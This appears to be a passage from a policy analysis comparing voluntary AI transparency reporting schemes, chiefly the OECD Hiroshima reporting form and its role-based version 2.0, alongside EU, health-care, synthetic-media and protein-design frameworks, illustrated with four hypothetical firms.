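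Many also found the purpose of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some could not tell whether the OECD was asking about particular models or company policy. Companies that both develop and use AI were unsure which role to answer in. Those that sell to other businesses had documents ready for their clients, but less practice in explaining themselves to the public. After reading one another's reports, which ran from about 10 to 60 pages, some suggested a length limit.

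### The argument for leaving the form vague

Some interviewees thought the vague term "advanced AI systems" was useful because it let companies use the form for kinds of AI that were only then becoming important. Ema and colleagues mention improved small language models, open-weight models (which anyone can download), systems that look up documents before answering, and agents that carry out tasks in several steps. If the OECD had defined advanced systems by model size, a company with a capable small model might have had to wait for a new edition of the form.

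This is a good argument for a broad definition of what a firm may report on, but a weaker one for unclear questions. The OECD could keep the broad definition, and exclude nobody, while telling respondents whether to describe their models or their policies.

Ema and colleagues advise against restructuring the questionnaire for different purposes or audiences because they think this could make it less flexible and less coherent. They propose that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report and, if it wishes, explain its approach to reporting. A hospital manager opening B's report would then know whether B wrote it for hospitals or investors. The researchers also plan a glossary because companies used words such as "safety" and "quality" differently.

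Their objection concerns purposes and audiences, not roles. B might write for hospitals one year and regulators the next, but it would be an application developer in both years. One could therefore accept their point about audiences and still want different questions for developers and deployers. They also do not defend the form exactly as it stood, since they planned to propose a more structured version without the overlaps.

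The first reports contain some evidence that open questions work as intended. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's early summary of the 19 reports, found that larger companies often focused on wide social risks such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations emphasised the concerns of their own sector, without the OECD having to write separate questions for each. But the summary also lists drop-down menus and modules for particular roles as possible improvements to the form. The OECD later designed version 2.0 to broaden participation, which suggests that an open form alone had not attracted as many kinds of firm as the OECD wanted.

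The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* takes the argument further, proposing to extend the framework to the whole supply chain, including the companies that make chips and provide computing power. Information could then travel in both directions, giving hospitals better evidence for choosing a system and letting model developers learn from what happens in use. The article also likens AI reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions. That comparison supports fixed questions better than open ones, because standardised disclosures are useful largely when every institution answers in the same way.

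Because the questions are open, each respondent also has to work out what they mean. To help, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) published a handbook with worksheets in November 2025, which the University of Tokyo (2026) describes as the core text of an event on how to prepare such reports. The handbook recommends involving management, technical staff, lawyers, communications, human resources and frontline employees. Fujitsu has a department for each of these, but at B, which has 40 staff, one person may do three of the jobs. Bogen and colleagues heard from stakeholders that the time needed to decide what to include could deter interested companies. If so, the vague questions that make the form usable by a wide range of firms may also discourage some of them from reporting.

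### Whether rankings would drive firms away

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented scoring criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers now warn auditors, rating agencies and journalists against simple scores, and want people to credit organisations that report for their openness. They would leave external audits to other schemes.

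They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If a rating agency gave a point for every technical standard a company mentions, B could mention ten and rise in the ranking without correcting a single dosing error. A ranking might also penalise a company for admitting problems that its competitors leave out, and in a voluntary scheme that company can stop reporting.

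Bogen and colleagues argue that weak comparability may also discourage firms from reporting, because a firm that reports to build its reputation gains little if readers cannot distinguish its practices from those of a less careful competitor. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. This is a reason to be cautious about the objections raised in Tokyo, since many participants worked for companies that a ranking would include. One of the framework's original aims was also to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures".

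Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom the report is for. A company that reports mainly to get its own departments to talk to each other loses nothing if outsiders cannot compare its answers, but one that wants to win customers needs them to see that it does better than others. The only evidence so far that rankings would deter firms is what some participants said at one meeting, and nobody has yet shown that a company refused to report, or stopped reporting, because of a ranking.

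### A menu of pledges: the EU AI Pact

The Hiroshima form lets a firm choose how to answer, while the EU AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that helps organisations prepare for the AI Act, lets it choose what to promise. But the EU AI Office (2024) set three core commitments for every signatory: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map which of its systems the Act would probably class as high-risk, and to improve its staff's understanding of AI.

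The AI Office then added ten optional commitments for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them. For example, a developer can promise to build in logs that make a system's actions traceable, and a deployer can promise to tell workers when it uses AI in their workplace. Firms can pick the commitments that suit them and add more later. A firm that can't meet a commitment alone because of its place in the supply chain can promise to contribute as best it can. The AI Office left out the duties for general-purpose models, which it expected codes of practice to cover.

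More than 230 organisations had signed the AI Pact by December 2025 and 105 had reported on their progress, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Of the signatories, 63% both provided and deployed AI systems, 18% only deployed them and 14% only provided them. The remaining 5% did neither, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*. The signatories that only deployed AI would number about 40, while the Hiroshima framework had received 24 reports in total. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Brittany Ferries, Porsche and Dedalus Healthcare as well as Google and OpenAI.

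These figures show that deployers will join a general scheme alongside model developers. They do not show that a menu of pledges attracts more firms than an open form, because making three general commitments takes much less work than answering 39 questions in public, and many signatories will have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Reports under the Pact are also hard to compare, because two firms that choose different pledges will report on different things.

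The EU AI Pact weakens one argument for using the same form for every organisation, because it shows that a single framework can treat developers and deployers differently. The AI Office sorted the Pact's optional commitments by role and kept a core that all participants share.

### The open form and the four firms

All four firms could use the version 1 form if they were in eligible countries, and its open wording would work well for some questions. For example, all four could answer the question about how they test whether a model or system is ready to leave development. A could describe the specialists it pays to provoke dangerous behaviour, and B could explain how it checks draft notes against recordings and counts the wrong doses. C could describe a trial on two wards before the rest of the hospital group started using the assistant, and D could report how often its tool refuses requests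 for toxins. Each answer would be informative, and the OECD would not have had to anticipate protein design when it wrote the form.

The question on telling people they are dealing with AI would work less well. The OECD asks about a system "developed by your organization". C's doctors are the ones who must tell patients about the recording, but C did not develop the assistant. C could ignore the wording and describe what the doctors say, or a cautious lawyer at C might write "not applicable", and the OECD would accept either answer.

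Under the AI Pact, A, B and D would choose mainly from the developers' list, and C from the deployers' list. For instance, C could promise to map the risks to its patients' rights, whether or not it had developed the system.

The open form would help C less when it reads other firms' reports. Suppose C is choosing between B's assistant and a competitor's. B has filed a 12-page report written for hospital buyers, and the competitor has filed a four-page report written for investors. If each firm had named its audience, C would know why the reports differ so much, but not which assistant gets more doses wrong.

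## The case for different questions for each role

Hospital group C could not tell from two very different reports whether B's assistant or its competitor's got more doses wrong. The comparison would be easier if both firms had answered the same questions, chosen for companies that build products on somebody else's model. That is one reason to divide a framework by role. Another is that a firm can answer reliably only for what it controls. B knows how it checks draft notes, but it can only repeat what A has told it about how A filtered its training data.

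Bogen and colleagues found this problem in the first Hiroshima reports. Niche application providers and advisory firms struggled with questions about data quality and risk mitigation because they often knew little about what their suppliers did. Companies that sell software to other businesses found questions about training data less relevant because their customers control the data that goes in. The researchers therefore want the framework to specify clearly which questions apply to whom, with separate guidance for model providers, organisations that deploy applications, and advisory or research bodies. They also want guidance to vary with company size, since a small firm may have no staff to spare for reporting.

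Their evidence comes from the 24 reports, interviews and a survey with 110 responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The survey therefore cannot show how many small firms want questions for their role. The reports are better evidence, because several organisations marked many questions as not applicable.

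Companies have made a similar case about regulation. *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from Business at OECD, which represents the private sector at the OECD, calls for rules that help organisations understand their responsibilities "according to their roles in the AI value chain". Firms could then take only the precautions that their actual risks require. Businesses have an obvious interest in narrow duties, but this matters less in voluntary reporting, where a firm's role affects only what it explains and a firm gains little by explaining less than its competitors.

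The OECD accepted much of the argument. In its launch note for version 2.0, the OECD (2026) says it distinguished between roles so that each organisation could focus on the questions most relevant to it. Its press release describes the revision as extending the framework "beyond large model developers".

### How the version 2.0 form works

A respondent first ticks its role or roles, or "other", and can also give its size. B would tick "application developer" and "small enterprise".

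The new version has 31 numbered questions, in the same seven sections as the 39 in version 1. Icons above each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. For example, a computer with a brain stands for model developers, and a person at a computer stands for application developers. The OECD notes beside the icons that others may respond where relevant.

Most questions have tick-boxes followed by a request for detail. On governance, for instance, a firm ticks which bodies oversee AI risk, such as the board or a committee, and then describes who has the final say. According to the OECD, this lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. Many questions also have a field for the tools and metrics a firm uses, which it can pick from an OECD catalogue.

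The fall from 39 questions to 31 exaggerates how much shorter the form has become, because the 31 include 43 lettered follow-ups. Some appear only after a "yes", but others are compulsory. Some items in Version 1 also contained several questions, so the two totals are not really comparable. But ticking a box is quicker than writing a paragraph, and B no longer has to guess what kind of practice the OECD has in mind.

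In a few places the OECD also adapts a single question to different roles. It asks all respondents how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", and explains in a note that the threshold may depend on the organisation's role. A could describe the level of ability at which its model would need extra safeguards. B could instead base its threshold on the severity of the harm, and treat any wrong dose that reaches a patient's file as unacceptable.

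The recommended questions depend on a firm's role but not its size. A model developer with eight staff has the same recommended questions as OpenAI, although Bogen and colleagues had asked for questions to fit both role and size. The OECD has tried to help small firms by simplifying the form for everyone. It also invites respondents to estimate the staff time and yearly cost of their compliance activities. This item is optional too, but if enough firms complete it, the answers could show whether small firms need a shorter list.

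### The 31 questions by role

| Recommended for | Questions | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three roles | 1, 2, 5–7, 10, 11, 13–15, 17, 20–25, 27, 29–31 | 21 | Classifying risks, privacy, cybersecurity, staff training |
| Model developers and application developers | 3, 4, 8, 9, 12, 16, 19, 28 | 8 | Exchanging incident reports, secure testing, copyright |
| Model developers only | 18 | 1 | Sources of training data |
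| Application developers and deployers | 26 | 1 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |

In total, 30 questions apply to model developers, 30 to application developers and 22 to deployers. The count for application developers includes question 2, on testing before and after release, where the middle icon lacks the text label that identifies the others. That icon is very likely the application developer's, because the application developer's icon is in the middle wherever all three appear and the file contains only three images. If it is not, the count for application developers is 29.

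Deployers therefore get a list about a quarter shorter than the lists for the other two roles. The proportion is similar when lettered follow-ups are counted, with 53 items for deployers and 72 for each of the other roles.

Application developers gain almost nothing from having their own list, because they share 29 of their 30 questions with model developers. The only difference is that A is asked to describe its training data and B is asked how people learn that they are dealing with AI. B has 40 staff, but its list is as long as that of a company that trains frontier models.

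This may be reasonable. Most of the eight questions that the OECD recommends for A and B but not for C cover things any software supplier should do, such as fixing reported vulnerabilities and keeping test systems separate from live ones. A sells to many software firms and B to many hospitals, and both need a way to hear about faults. The question about investing in safety research and the training-data part of the copyright question suit a firm of 40 less well.

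Bogen and colleagues make a different main division. Their recommendation on guidance distinguishes model developers from deployers, and counts "integrators", which build other firms' models into their own systems, as deployers. That would group B with C. Elsewhere they separate integrators from other deployers, because a hospital mainly reads reports to choose a product, while an integrator may both read and write them. No single division groups B correctly on every subject, because B resembles C on training data, which neither of them chose, but resembles A on customers' complaints.

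A larger weakness is that the OECD adapted the form to each role almost entirely by removing questions. No question is specific to application developers or to deployers. The OECD still does not ask about B's standing instructions to A's model. It asks deployers who checks a system's output before someone acts on it only in a question about AI agents. C's most important safeguard is a doctor who reads the draft before signing it, and C would have to report this without being asked.

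Some roles also get questions that hardly suit them. The OECD's question 20, on publishing statistics about how people use AI, comes from the New Delhi commitments for frontier companies, but the OECD recommends it to hospitals as well.

### The questions that deployers can skip

Deployers can reasonably skip most of the nine questions that the OECD does not recommend for them. For example, a hospital that buys a finished product has no training data to describe and is unlikely to run a reward scheme for people who find security holes.

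In Question 3, by contrast, the OECD asks whether an organisation can receive incident reports from third parties and share its own, and recommends the question only for model developers and application developers. But in the dosing case, neither B nor A can trace the error unless C reports it. In two related questions, all respondents should explain how they use incident reports to correct problems and whether they keep records of what they did. They may also say when they would tell outsiders about an incident, but this is optional. A reader can therefore learn whether B is able to receive a hospital's incident report without learning whether the hospital would send one.

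Question 26, on telling people they are dealing with AI, has the opposite problem. The OECD recommends it for deployers, but it has kept the version 1 wording about a system "developed by your organization". C's cautious lawyer would still have a reason to write "not applicable", and this question has no box for that.

It is also unclear how much C may skip. The OECD says organisations must answer every question, but it uses icons only to recommend questions for each role. The most likely way to reconcile the two is the "not applicable" box, which 22 of the 31 questions have, including all nine that the OECD does not recommend for deployers. So on the strictest reading, the shorter list saves C little more than the time it takes to write nine explanations.

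Under version 1, a firm that wrote "not applicable" many times had to explain why and could look evasive. In version 2.0, the icons show readers that the OECD did not expect a hospital to describe its training data.

The OECD offers respondents three other ways to cut the work:

- Question 7 has a table of six stages in the life of an AI system, from planning to monitoring, and a firm may leave blank any stage that does not apply to its role.
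- On cybersecurity, a firm can tick a box saying that it has delegated the responsibilities by contract to a model or infrastructure provider.
- A firm can describe its cybersecurity, or the security of its testing, in general terms under "other" without going through the lists. The list on testing alone has 15 measures.

These options help B more than the icons do, since B's recommended list is long. They also make B's report harder to interpret, because a blank stage may mean either that B has no part in it or that B has a part in it but does nothing.

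### How B would answer four of the questions

The first example is question 3, on the exchange of incident reports. B would tick that it both receives and shares them. In a table of possible contacts, it would mark its business customers as having access at all times and its suppliers as having access when relevant. It would then have to explain how it decides this and what kind of information it shares. B might write that hospitals can call a support line at any hour, and that it passes faults on to A once it has reproduced them without using patient data. That answer would be valuable to C, which would learn that its complaint about the 50 milligrams might eventually reach the company that trained the model.

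The table of stages in question 7 suits B fairly well. B would leave "collect and process data" blank. It could explain how it writes and tests its instructions to A's model under "build, integrate and interpret model", and how it compares a sample of draft notes with the recordings under "verify and validate". It could report how often doctors correct a dose under "operate and monitor". But B would have to think of all this itself. A competitor could fill the same boxes with the names of three software packages, and C could not tell whether that firm had never tested its instructions or had tested them without saying so. B must also describe how it ensures data quality when collecting data, even though it left that stage blank.

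Question 11, on cybersecurity, lets firms report that they have delegated responsibilities, which is both useful and risky. In the part on protecting valuable assets such as model weights, B can tick the box for delegated responsibilities because A holds the weights. B should also tick the measures it takes to protect its own instructions. The same box appears in the part on staff who might misuse their access, but A cannot vet B's employees. The OECD does not ask which supplier has taken on the work or what the contract requires of it. B can name A in the free-text answer that follows. If it doesn't, C will know that someone else is responsible for part of the security, but not whose report to read next.

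Question 18, on the sources of training data, is the only one that the OECD recommends to A and not to B. If B uses A's model unchanged, "not applicable" is the right answer, and B can give it in a few seconds. But if B has trained the model further on old medical notes, as in the earlier example about the EU rules, it holds what may be the most sensitive training data in the supply chain. Patients would want to know where the notes came from and whether anyone removed the names, but B could conclude from the icon that it need not answer.

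### What "other" offers a data labeller or an adviser

An organisation that ticks "other" writes in what it does. No icon represents this category, so the organisation has to go through all 31 questions and judge for itself which are relevant, much as every respondent did under version 1.

A firm that labels training data for model developers could fill in the data stage of question 7, describe how it checks its workers' labels, and explain how it protects the personal details they see. Question 18 mentions data annotation, but only as something a model developer should disclose about its suppliers. The form has no question about how an annotation firm treats its own workers, so the firm could complete it conscientiously without mentioning harmful labour practices, the risk most particular to its business. Yet the OECD notes in its due diligence guidance that such practices have occurred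 in data enrichment, the wider field that includes labelling.

An adviser has less to report. Data Privacy and AI, a consulting firm in the first Hiroshima round, used its report to outline how it advises clients, according to Bogen and colleagues. This may interest prospective clients, but it describes other organisations' risk management only indirectly. If the firm writes that it recommends testing for bias, readers do not learn whether any client did so. Advisers also use AI, and one that drafts its advice with a chatbot could tick "deployer" and answer 22 questions about that use. Those answers would be more concrete but would have little to do with why clients hire the firm.

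Bogen and colleagues had asked for guidance specifically for advisory and research organisations. The OECD lets such organisations report but has not told them what to write. Leaving advisers out of the role divisions probably does little harm, since the danger rarely comes from their own systems. Leaving out annotators does more harm, because a labelling mistake can pass into a model and then into every product built on it.

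### Role divisions in Canada, Japan and the OECD's due diligence guidance

The Hiroshima form is one of several voluntary schemes that divide firms by role, and they divide them differently.

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI distinguishes two roles, developers and managers. Developers choose the methods and data, and build and test the model. Managers put a system into operation, set its parameters, control who has access and monitor it. The code adds measures for publicly available systems, so a firm's commitments depend on both its role and how many people its system could reach.

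Japan's AI Guidelines for Business have three roles: developers, providers and business users. A provider builds AI into a product or service and supplies it to others, so the role closely matches the OECD's application developer. The guidelines have a common part for all three roles and a separate part for each. A provider therefore gets material written for providers, whereas the OECD gives B a long list of shared questions and only one question that A does not get.

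In its due diligence guidance, the OECD sorts enterprises into three groups by activity. The first supplies inputs such as labelled data. The second designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems. The third uses AI in its operations, products or services. The OECD then gives practical suggestions for each group. For example, to find risks, it suggests that suppliers of inputs find out which of their customers develop AI and what kinds of system they make, and that firms that develop or operate systems keep an up-to-date register of them.

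| Scheme | A (general-purpose model) | B (note-taking assistant) | C (hospital group) | Data-labelling firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima form, version 2.0 | Model developer | Application developer | Deployer | Other |
| OECD due diligence guidance | Develops or operates AI | Develops or operates AI | User | Supplier of inputs |
| Canada's voluntary code | Mainly a developer | Probably a manager | Unclear, since B runs the assistant | No role of its own |
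| Japan's guidelines | Mainly a developer | Provider | Business user | No role of its own |

C has the most stable role, as a user of what others have built, although Canada's two roles do not fit it well. B's role varies the most. The due diligence guidance groups it with A, but Japan gives it a separate role, and Canada probably would too. A firm in B's position that works in several countries therefore has to check its role against each scheme's definitions.

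The Hiroshima framework and the OECD's due diligence guidance classify roles differently, although the OECD describes the two as aligned. The guidance lists data labellers separately, while the Hiroshima form includes them only under "other". The guidance also lists the Canadian and Japanese provisions that correspond to each of its steps, but the OECD cautions that this does not make the schemes equivalent.

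Unlike the form, the guidance also weighs a firm's size alongside its involvement in a harm and the severity of that harm when recommending how much work the firm should do. B is small, but its product can contribute directly to a patient receiving the wrong dose, so it could not expect to do much less than a larger competitor. Under the same approach to reporting, B would be excused from the question on research investment but still be expected to answer fully about testing.

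### Fine-tuning, agents and blurred roles

Critics of role-based questions can object that firms no longer fit the roles. For example, B writes software but also does some model training when it fine-tunes a model, and the IT department at C, which buys software, may start to build its own. The OECD concedes in its due diligence guidance that supply-chain roles are "non-linear and overlapping", and tells enterprises in several groups to adjust their work accordingly.

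Whether fine-tuning makes B a model developer has little effect on its recommended list of questions. If B decides that it counts as one and ticks that box too, the list grows from 30 questions to 31. The extra question is about training data, which B ought to explain because it trained on patients' notes. If B decides that it does not count, it can still answer the question under the note for others. The only real risk is that B takes the missing icon as permission not to answer.

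The boundary between deployers and application developers matters more. Suppose C's IT department stops buying B's assistant and connects A's model to the hospital's records itself. C now does much of what B used to do, but the OECD defines application developers as organisations that make their product available to deployers, and C has built the tool only for its own doctors. If C ticks both roles, it has 30 recommended questions. If it reads the definition literally and ticks only "deployer", it has 22 and misses, among others, the questions on secure testing and fixing vulnerabilities, which began to apply when it built the tool.

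AI agents make the roles harder to apply. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post from December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations that had filed version 2.0 reports already build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of finding the risks that agents bring. Only eight of the 26 described looking beyond the model to the tools and data an agent can reach, the systems it connects to and the work it supports. One of those eight had fewer than ten employees, so the wider approach does not require a large safety department. The other 18 may do something similar without reporting it.

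An agent's risks depend on a combination of choices that no one role controls. Say B adds a feature that lets its assistant send prescriptions to the hospital pharmacy. A's model works out the steps, B decides which tools the model may use, and C decides which patient records and ordering systems the agent can enter. The mistaken 50 milligrams could then become an order instead of staying in a draft note for a doctor to read.

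The OECD responded by dropping the division by role for questions about agents. It recommends the main question on agents to all three roles and has added items on agents to several other questions that everyone should answer. This is sensible, and it partly supports the critics, because the OECD itself found no useful way to divide the questions when several firms shape a risk together.

The roles may still be useful elsewhere. Respondents can tick several, so overlap does no harm as long as they tick every role that might apply. The OECD could also rely less on labels by asking about activities, as it does in the due diligence guidance. B could answer "Have you trained or fine-tuned a model?" more easily than "Are you a model developer?", and firms that answer "yes" could then be shown the question on training data.

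Overlap is less worrying than a gap, where each firm believes a task belongs to the other. In the question on agents, B and C could both tick "human oversight", B because it assumes the hospital's doctors approve every order, and C because it assumes B's software stops any order that looks wrong. Both would have ticked the right box, but nobody would be checking the dose. The form has no question on where one firm's checks end and the next firm's begin. Such a question would apply equally well to A, B and C, so it belongs in the part of the form shared by all roles.

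## The case for separate frameworks for specialised tools and deployers

The argument for separate frameworks is that firms with the same role can pose very different risks. In version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form, the OECD recommends the same 22 questions to a hospital group and to a ferry company whose only AI is a booking chatbot. It also recommends the same 30 questions to D and A, because both train models.

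A hospital may find it hard even to notice the harm. Duke-Margolis (2026), an American health policy institute, notes that patients and their families are often the first to spot safety problems, but clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them. C should therefore explain how it finds errors that patients cannot see. A voice-cloning firm needs to know whether the person whose voice it copies has consented, and whether listeners can tell that the speech is synthetic. A protein-design laboratory has to decide which requests to refuse and which customers to trust.

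A general form can only include a broad question for all three about how they identify and reduce risks. Each can give a sensible answer, but a voice-cloning firm could do so without mentioning consent.

### Health care: one card per product

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American public-private partnership, has drafted a standard form for describing AI products in health care, the *Applied Model Card*. Each card covers one product in one medical use, whereas a Hiroshima report gives an overview of an organisation. The template groups its metrics under usefulness, fairness and safety. For each group, the developer enters the goal, the result and what the result means, and describes the test and the data. Other fields cover clinical trials and whether the hospital should inform patients or ask for their consent.

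This is much closer to what C needs when it chooses between B's assistant and a competitor's. B could report the share of doses its assistant got wrong in a test on 2,000 consultations, and whether that share was higher for patients with strong accents. But the template allows different metrics, so if the competitor reports how many notes doctors accepted without changes, C cannot compare the two results.

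CHAI expects vendors to complete the card, along with health organisations that develop their own tools. Hospitals can use the cards when buying products or keeping track of those they already run. C therefore mainly reads cards, even though the framework was written for its sector, and would complete one only if its IT department built a tool. Patients would not learn from a card for B's assistant how carefully C's doctors check the drafts.

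CHAI's *Who we are* reports nearly 3,000 member organisations, including 218 health systems. Only 36 organisations have backed CHAI's public registry of cards. They include Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic, and two companies that sell note-taking assistants much like B's, Nabla and Ambience Healthcare. An organisation can back the registry without publishing a card, so the count of 36 is better evidence of interest than of uptake.

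### Synthetic media: published case studies

Firms that make or spread AI-generated images, audio and video already have their own voluntary framework. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI (PAI), covers organisations that build the technology (builders), create media with it (creators), or share or publish the results (distributors). A voice-cloning firm is a builder, a studio that uses its tool in a documentary is a creator, and a platform such as TikTok is a distributor.

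PAI asks for a case study instead of a completed questionnaire. Each organisation that joins promises a public account of applying the framework to a real problem (Partnership on AI, 2024). The template, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (Partnership on AI, 2024), requires the organisation's size, its role in the case and its aims. It also suggests describing any internal or external tensions over the policy or product.

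The summaries that accompany Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery* cover a range of cases. Truepic wrote about pictures from conflict zones, and TikTok about its rules for labelling AI content. PAI's own case dealt partly with fake audio and whether politicians, as public figures, need to consent to it. PAI thought following its advice on disclosure might have prevented harm in two of the examples. A voice-cloning firm could learn more from cases like these than from most answers about corporate governance.

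The framework started with ten organisations from industry, media and civil society. Synthesia, which makes videos with synthetic presenters, names Adobe, the BBC and Bumble as fellow launch partners in *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024). PAI explains in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that it wanted a balance of the three roles, partly to show how a model builder's choices can affect a newsroom far downstream.

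By 2025, 18 supporters had contributed case studies. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), from Partnership on AI (PAI), turns them into recommendations for each role, but PAI calls the sample limited. PAI does not audit its supporters, and an organisation that picks its own case is unlikely to pick one it handled badly. The cases also cover different problems, so readers can learn a good deal from those of TikTok and Truepic but cannot tell from them which company does more.

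### The EU code on marking AI-generated content

Besides its code of practice for general-purpose models, the EU has one that covers many of the same firms as PAI's framework. The European Commission published the final text of this second code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), on 10 June 2026. The code has one section for providers and another for deployers.

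Section 1 is for providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text. They commit to marking the output so that software can detect it, usually with both digitally signed information attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry attached information, so the watermark is enough there. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) is exempt from watermarking because current methods are too unreliable on it.

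Section 2 is for deployers, who commit to labelling deep fakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review and editorial responsibility.

The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply.

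Unlike the AI Pact, the code does not let firms pick individual commitments. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that an organisation signs a whole section, and that one with both roles should sign both sections. In September, the European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories for Section 1 and 192 for Section 2, with some organisations on both lists. Resemble.ai, which makes synthetic voices, had signed both. Synthesia and Corti, a Danish company that makes AI for health care, had signed Section 1. The signatories of Section 2 included Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and a number of Greek news sites.

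About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. This is the best evidence so far that small firms and deployers will join a scheme with a section written for them. But the law gave them a strong reason to sign. Firms that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

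The code also addresses B's dependence on A, which is a problem for B in every framework. If A has already built a watermark into its model, B may rely on A's test results, but B remains responsible for marking its notes. A developer that supplies only a model has no legal duty to mark, but can sign Section 1 voluntarily to help its customers.

The code gives the public little information about companies. Signatories must document how they comply and show this documentation to the authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. Readers learn that a picture came from an AI system, but little about how the system's maker manages other risks. For example, a watermark on B's draft note would not address the 50 milligrams.

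### A survey of companies that use AI

The AI Company Data Initiative is aimed at companies throughout the economy, most of which use AI without selling it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, launched it in 2024 with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Companies can take a free survey on topics such as how they buy AI, who oversees it and how it affects their workers. The survey requires no technical expertise, and companies that complete it receive a scorecard comparing them with others.

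Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) contains the first results, for 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The foundation chose these companies itself rather than relying on volunteers. It included more companies from sectors where it judged that AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and mainly chose companies with a high market value and many employees. It also balanced developed and emerging markets and added some companies nominated by investors.

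A language model then read each company's public documents and filled in the survey, but only where the documents contained explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and the foundation invited the companies to correct and add to the results.

| Practice | Share of companies with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| A strategy or guidelines on AI | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
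| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

These figures measure what companies disclose, which may be much less than what they do. A hospital group whose doctors check every note but which has never published a policy on this would count among the 87.6% without evidence of human oversight. Still, the pattern is informative, because companies were over three times as likely to disclose a strategy as a policy on human oversight. The survey suits C better than the Hiroshima form does on this point, because the form covers human oversight only for agents.

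The survey also suits some firms that found parts of the Hiroshima form did not apply to them. TELUS, the parent company of TELUS Digital, appears in the foundation's case studies on diversity, staff training and the environment.

The sample includes 261 health care companies, and C could be one of them if it is large and listed on a stock exchange. B has only 40 staff, so it is almost certainly not in the sample. The method gives the foundation wide coverage without relying on companies to volunteer, but the results cover large companies and leave out most small deployers.

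### D and other specialised models

D has no patients and makes no synthetic media, so little in either the CHAI or PAI framework applies to it. The EU's compute thresholds don't cover it either. Peppin et al. (2025) note that the AI Act mentions biological risk as one of the systemic risks of general-purpose models.

A White House executive order, since rescinded, could have covered D. As Peppin et al. note, the order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the one for other models. A start-up can afford that much computing, so a firm like D could plausibly have reached it.

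Protein designers have a voluntary framework of their own, the 2024 community commitments on the responsible development of AI for protein design. The commitments grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). According to GeekWire, the signatories promise to review new models for safety and security before release and to report on their research practices. They also promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards. The Decoder quotes their reasoning that a designed protein can do no harm until somebody makes it, which makes DNA manufacturing "a key biosecurity checkpoint".

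These promises fit D's risks well, but D cannot make them as a company. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signatories as over 170 scientists who lead research teams. D's chief scientist could sign but might then leave for another employer. A laboratory also cannot learn from the list of signatories which tests D ran on its latest model or which requests it refuses.

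Published safeguards seem to be rare among biological AI models. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 360 such models compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Fewer than 3% of them, or about ten, had any safeguards. Such datasets depend largely on what developers publish, so a firm that quietly checks its customers could look like one that does nothing. Many biological models are also harmless, and their developers may have had no reason to add safeguards. The figure is dated too, since Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that the database has grown to 1,196 models.

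A few developers do publish this kind of information. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, collects what the makers of biological tools have published about misuse. Its entry for AlphaFold 3, a protein tool from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, records that users must log in to a secure server and that the two companies published a statement on possible misuse, consulted experts and ran evaluations. Under a framework for biological tools, D could report the same kinds of facts on a single page.

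The evaluations would be the hardest part. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes a growing number of tests of whether general-purpose models help people do dangerous biological work, but finds less published research that directly measures what specialised biological models can do. A can therefore report a score on a test that others use, while D may have to invent its own. NTI | bio and Concordia AI recently launched a working group on evaluation practice, which may eventually help.

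### Where the four firms fit

| Framework | A (general-purpose model) | B (note-taking assistant) | C (hospital group) | D (protein-design model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI model card | Out, unless it sells a health product | In, with a card for its assistant | Mainly a reader | Probably out: its customers are laboratories |
| PAI framework | A builder, if its model makes images, audio or video | Out | Out, unless it publishes synthetic media | Out |
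| Protein design commitments | Out | Out | Out | Its lead scientists can sign |
| AI Company Data Initiative | Can take the survey | Can take the survey, but too small for the sample | Closest to the intended audience | Can take the survey, but too small for the sample |
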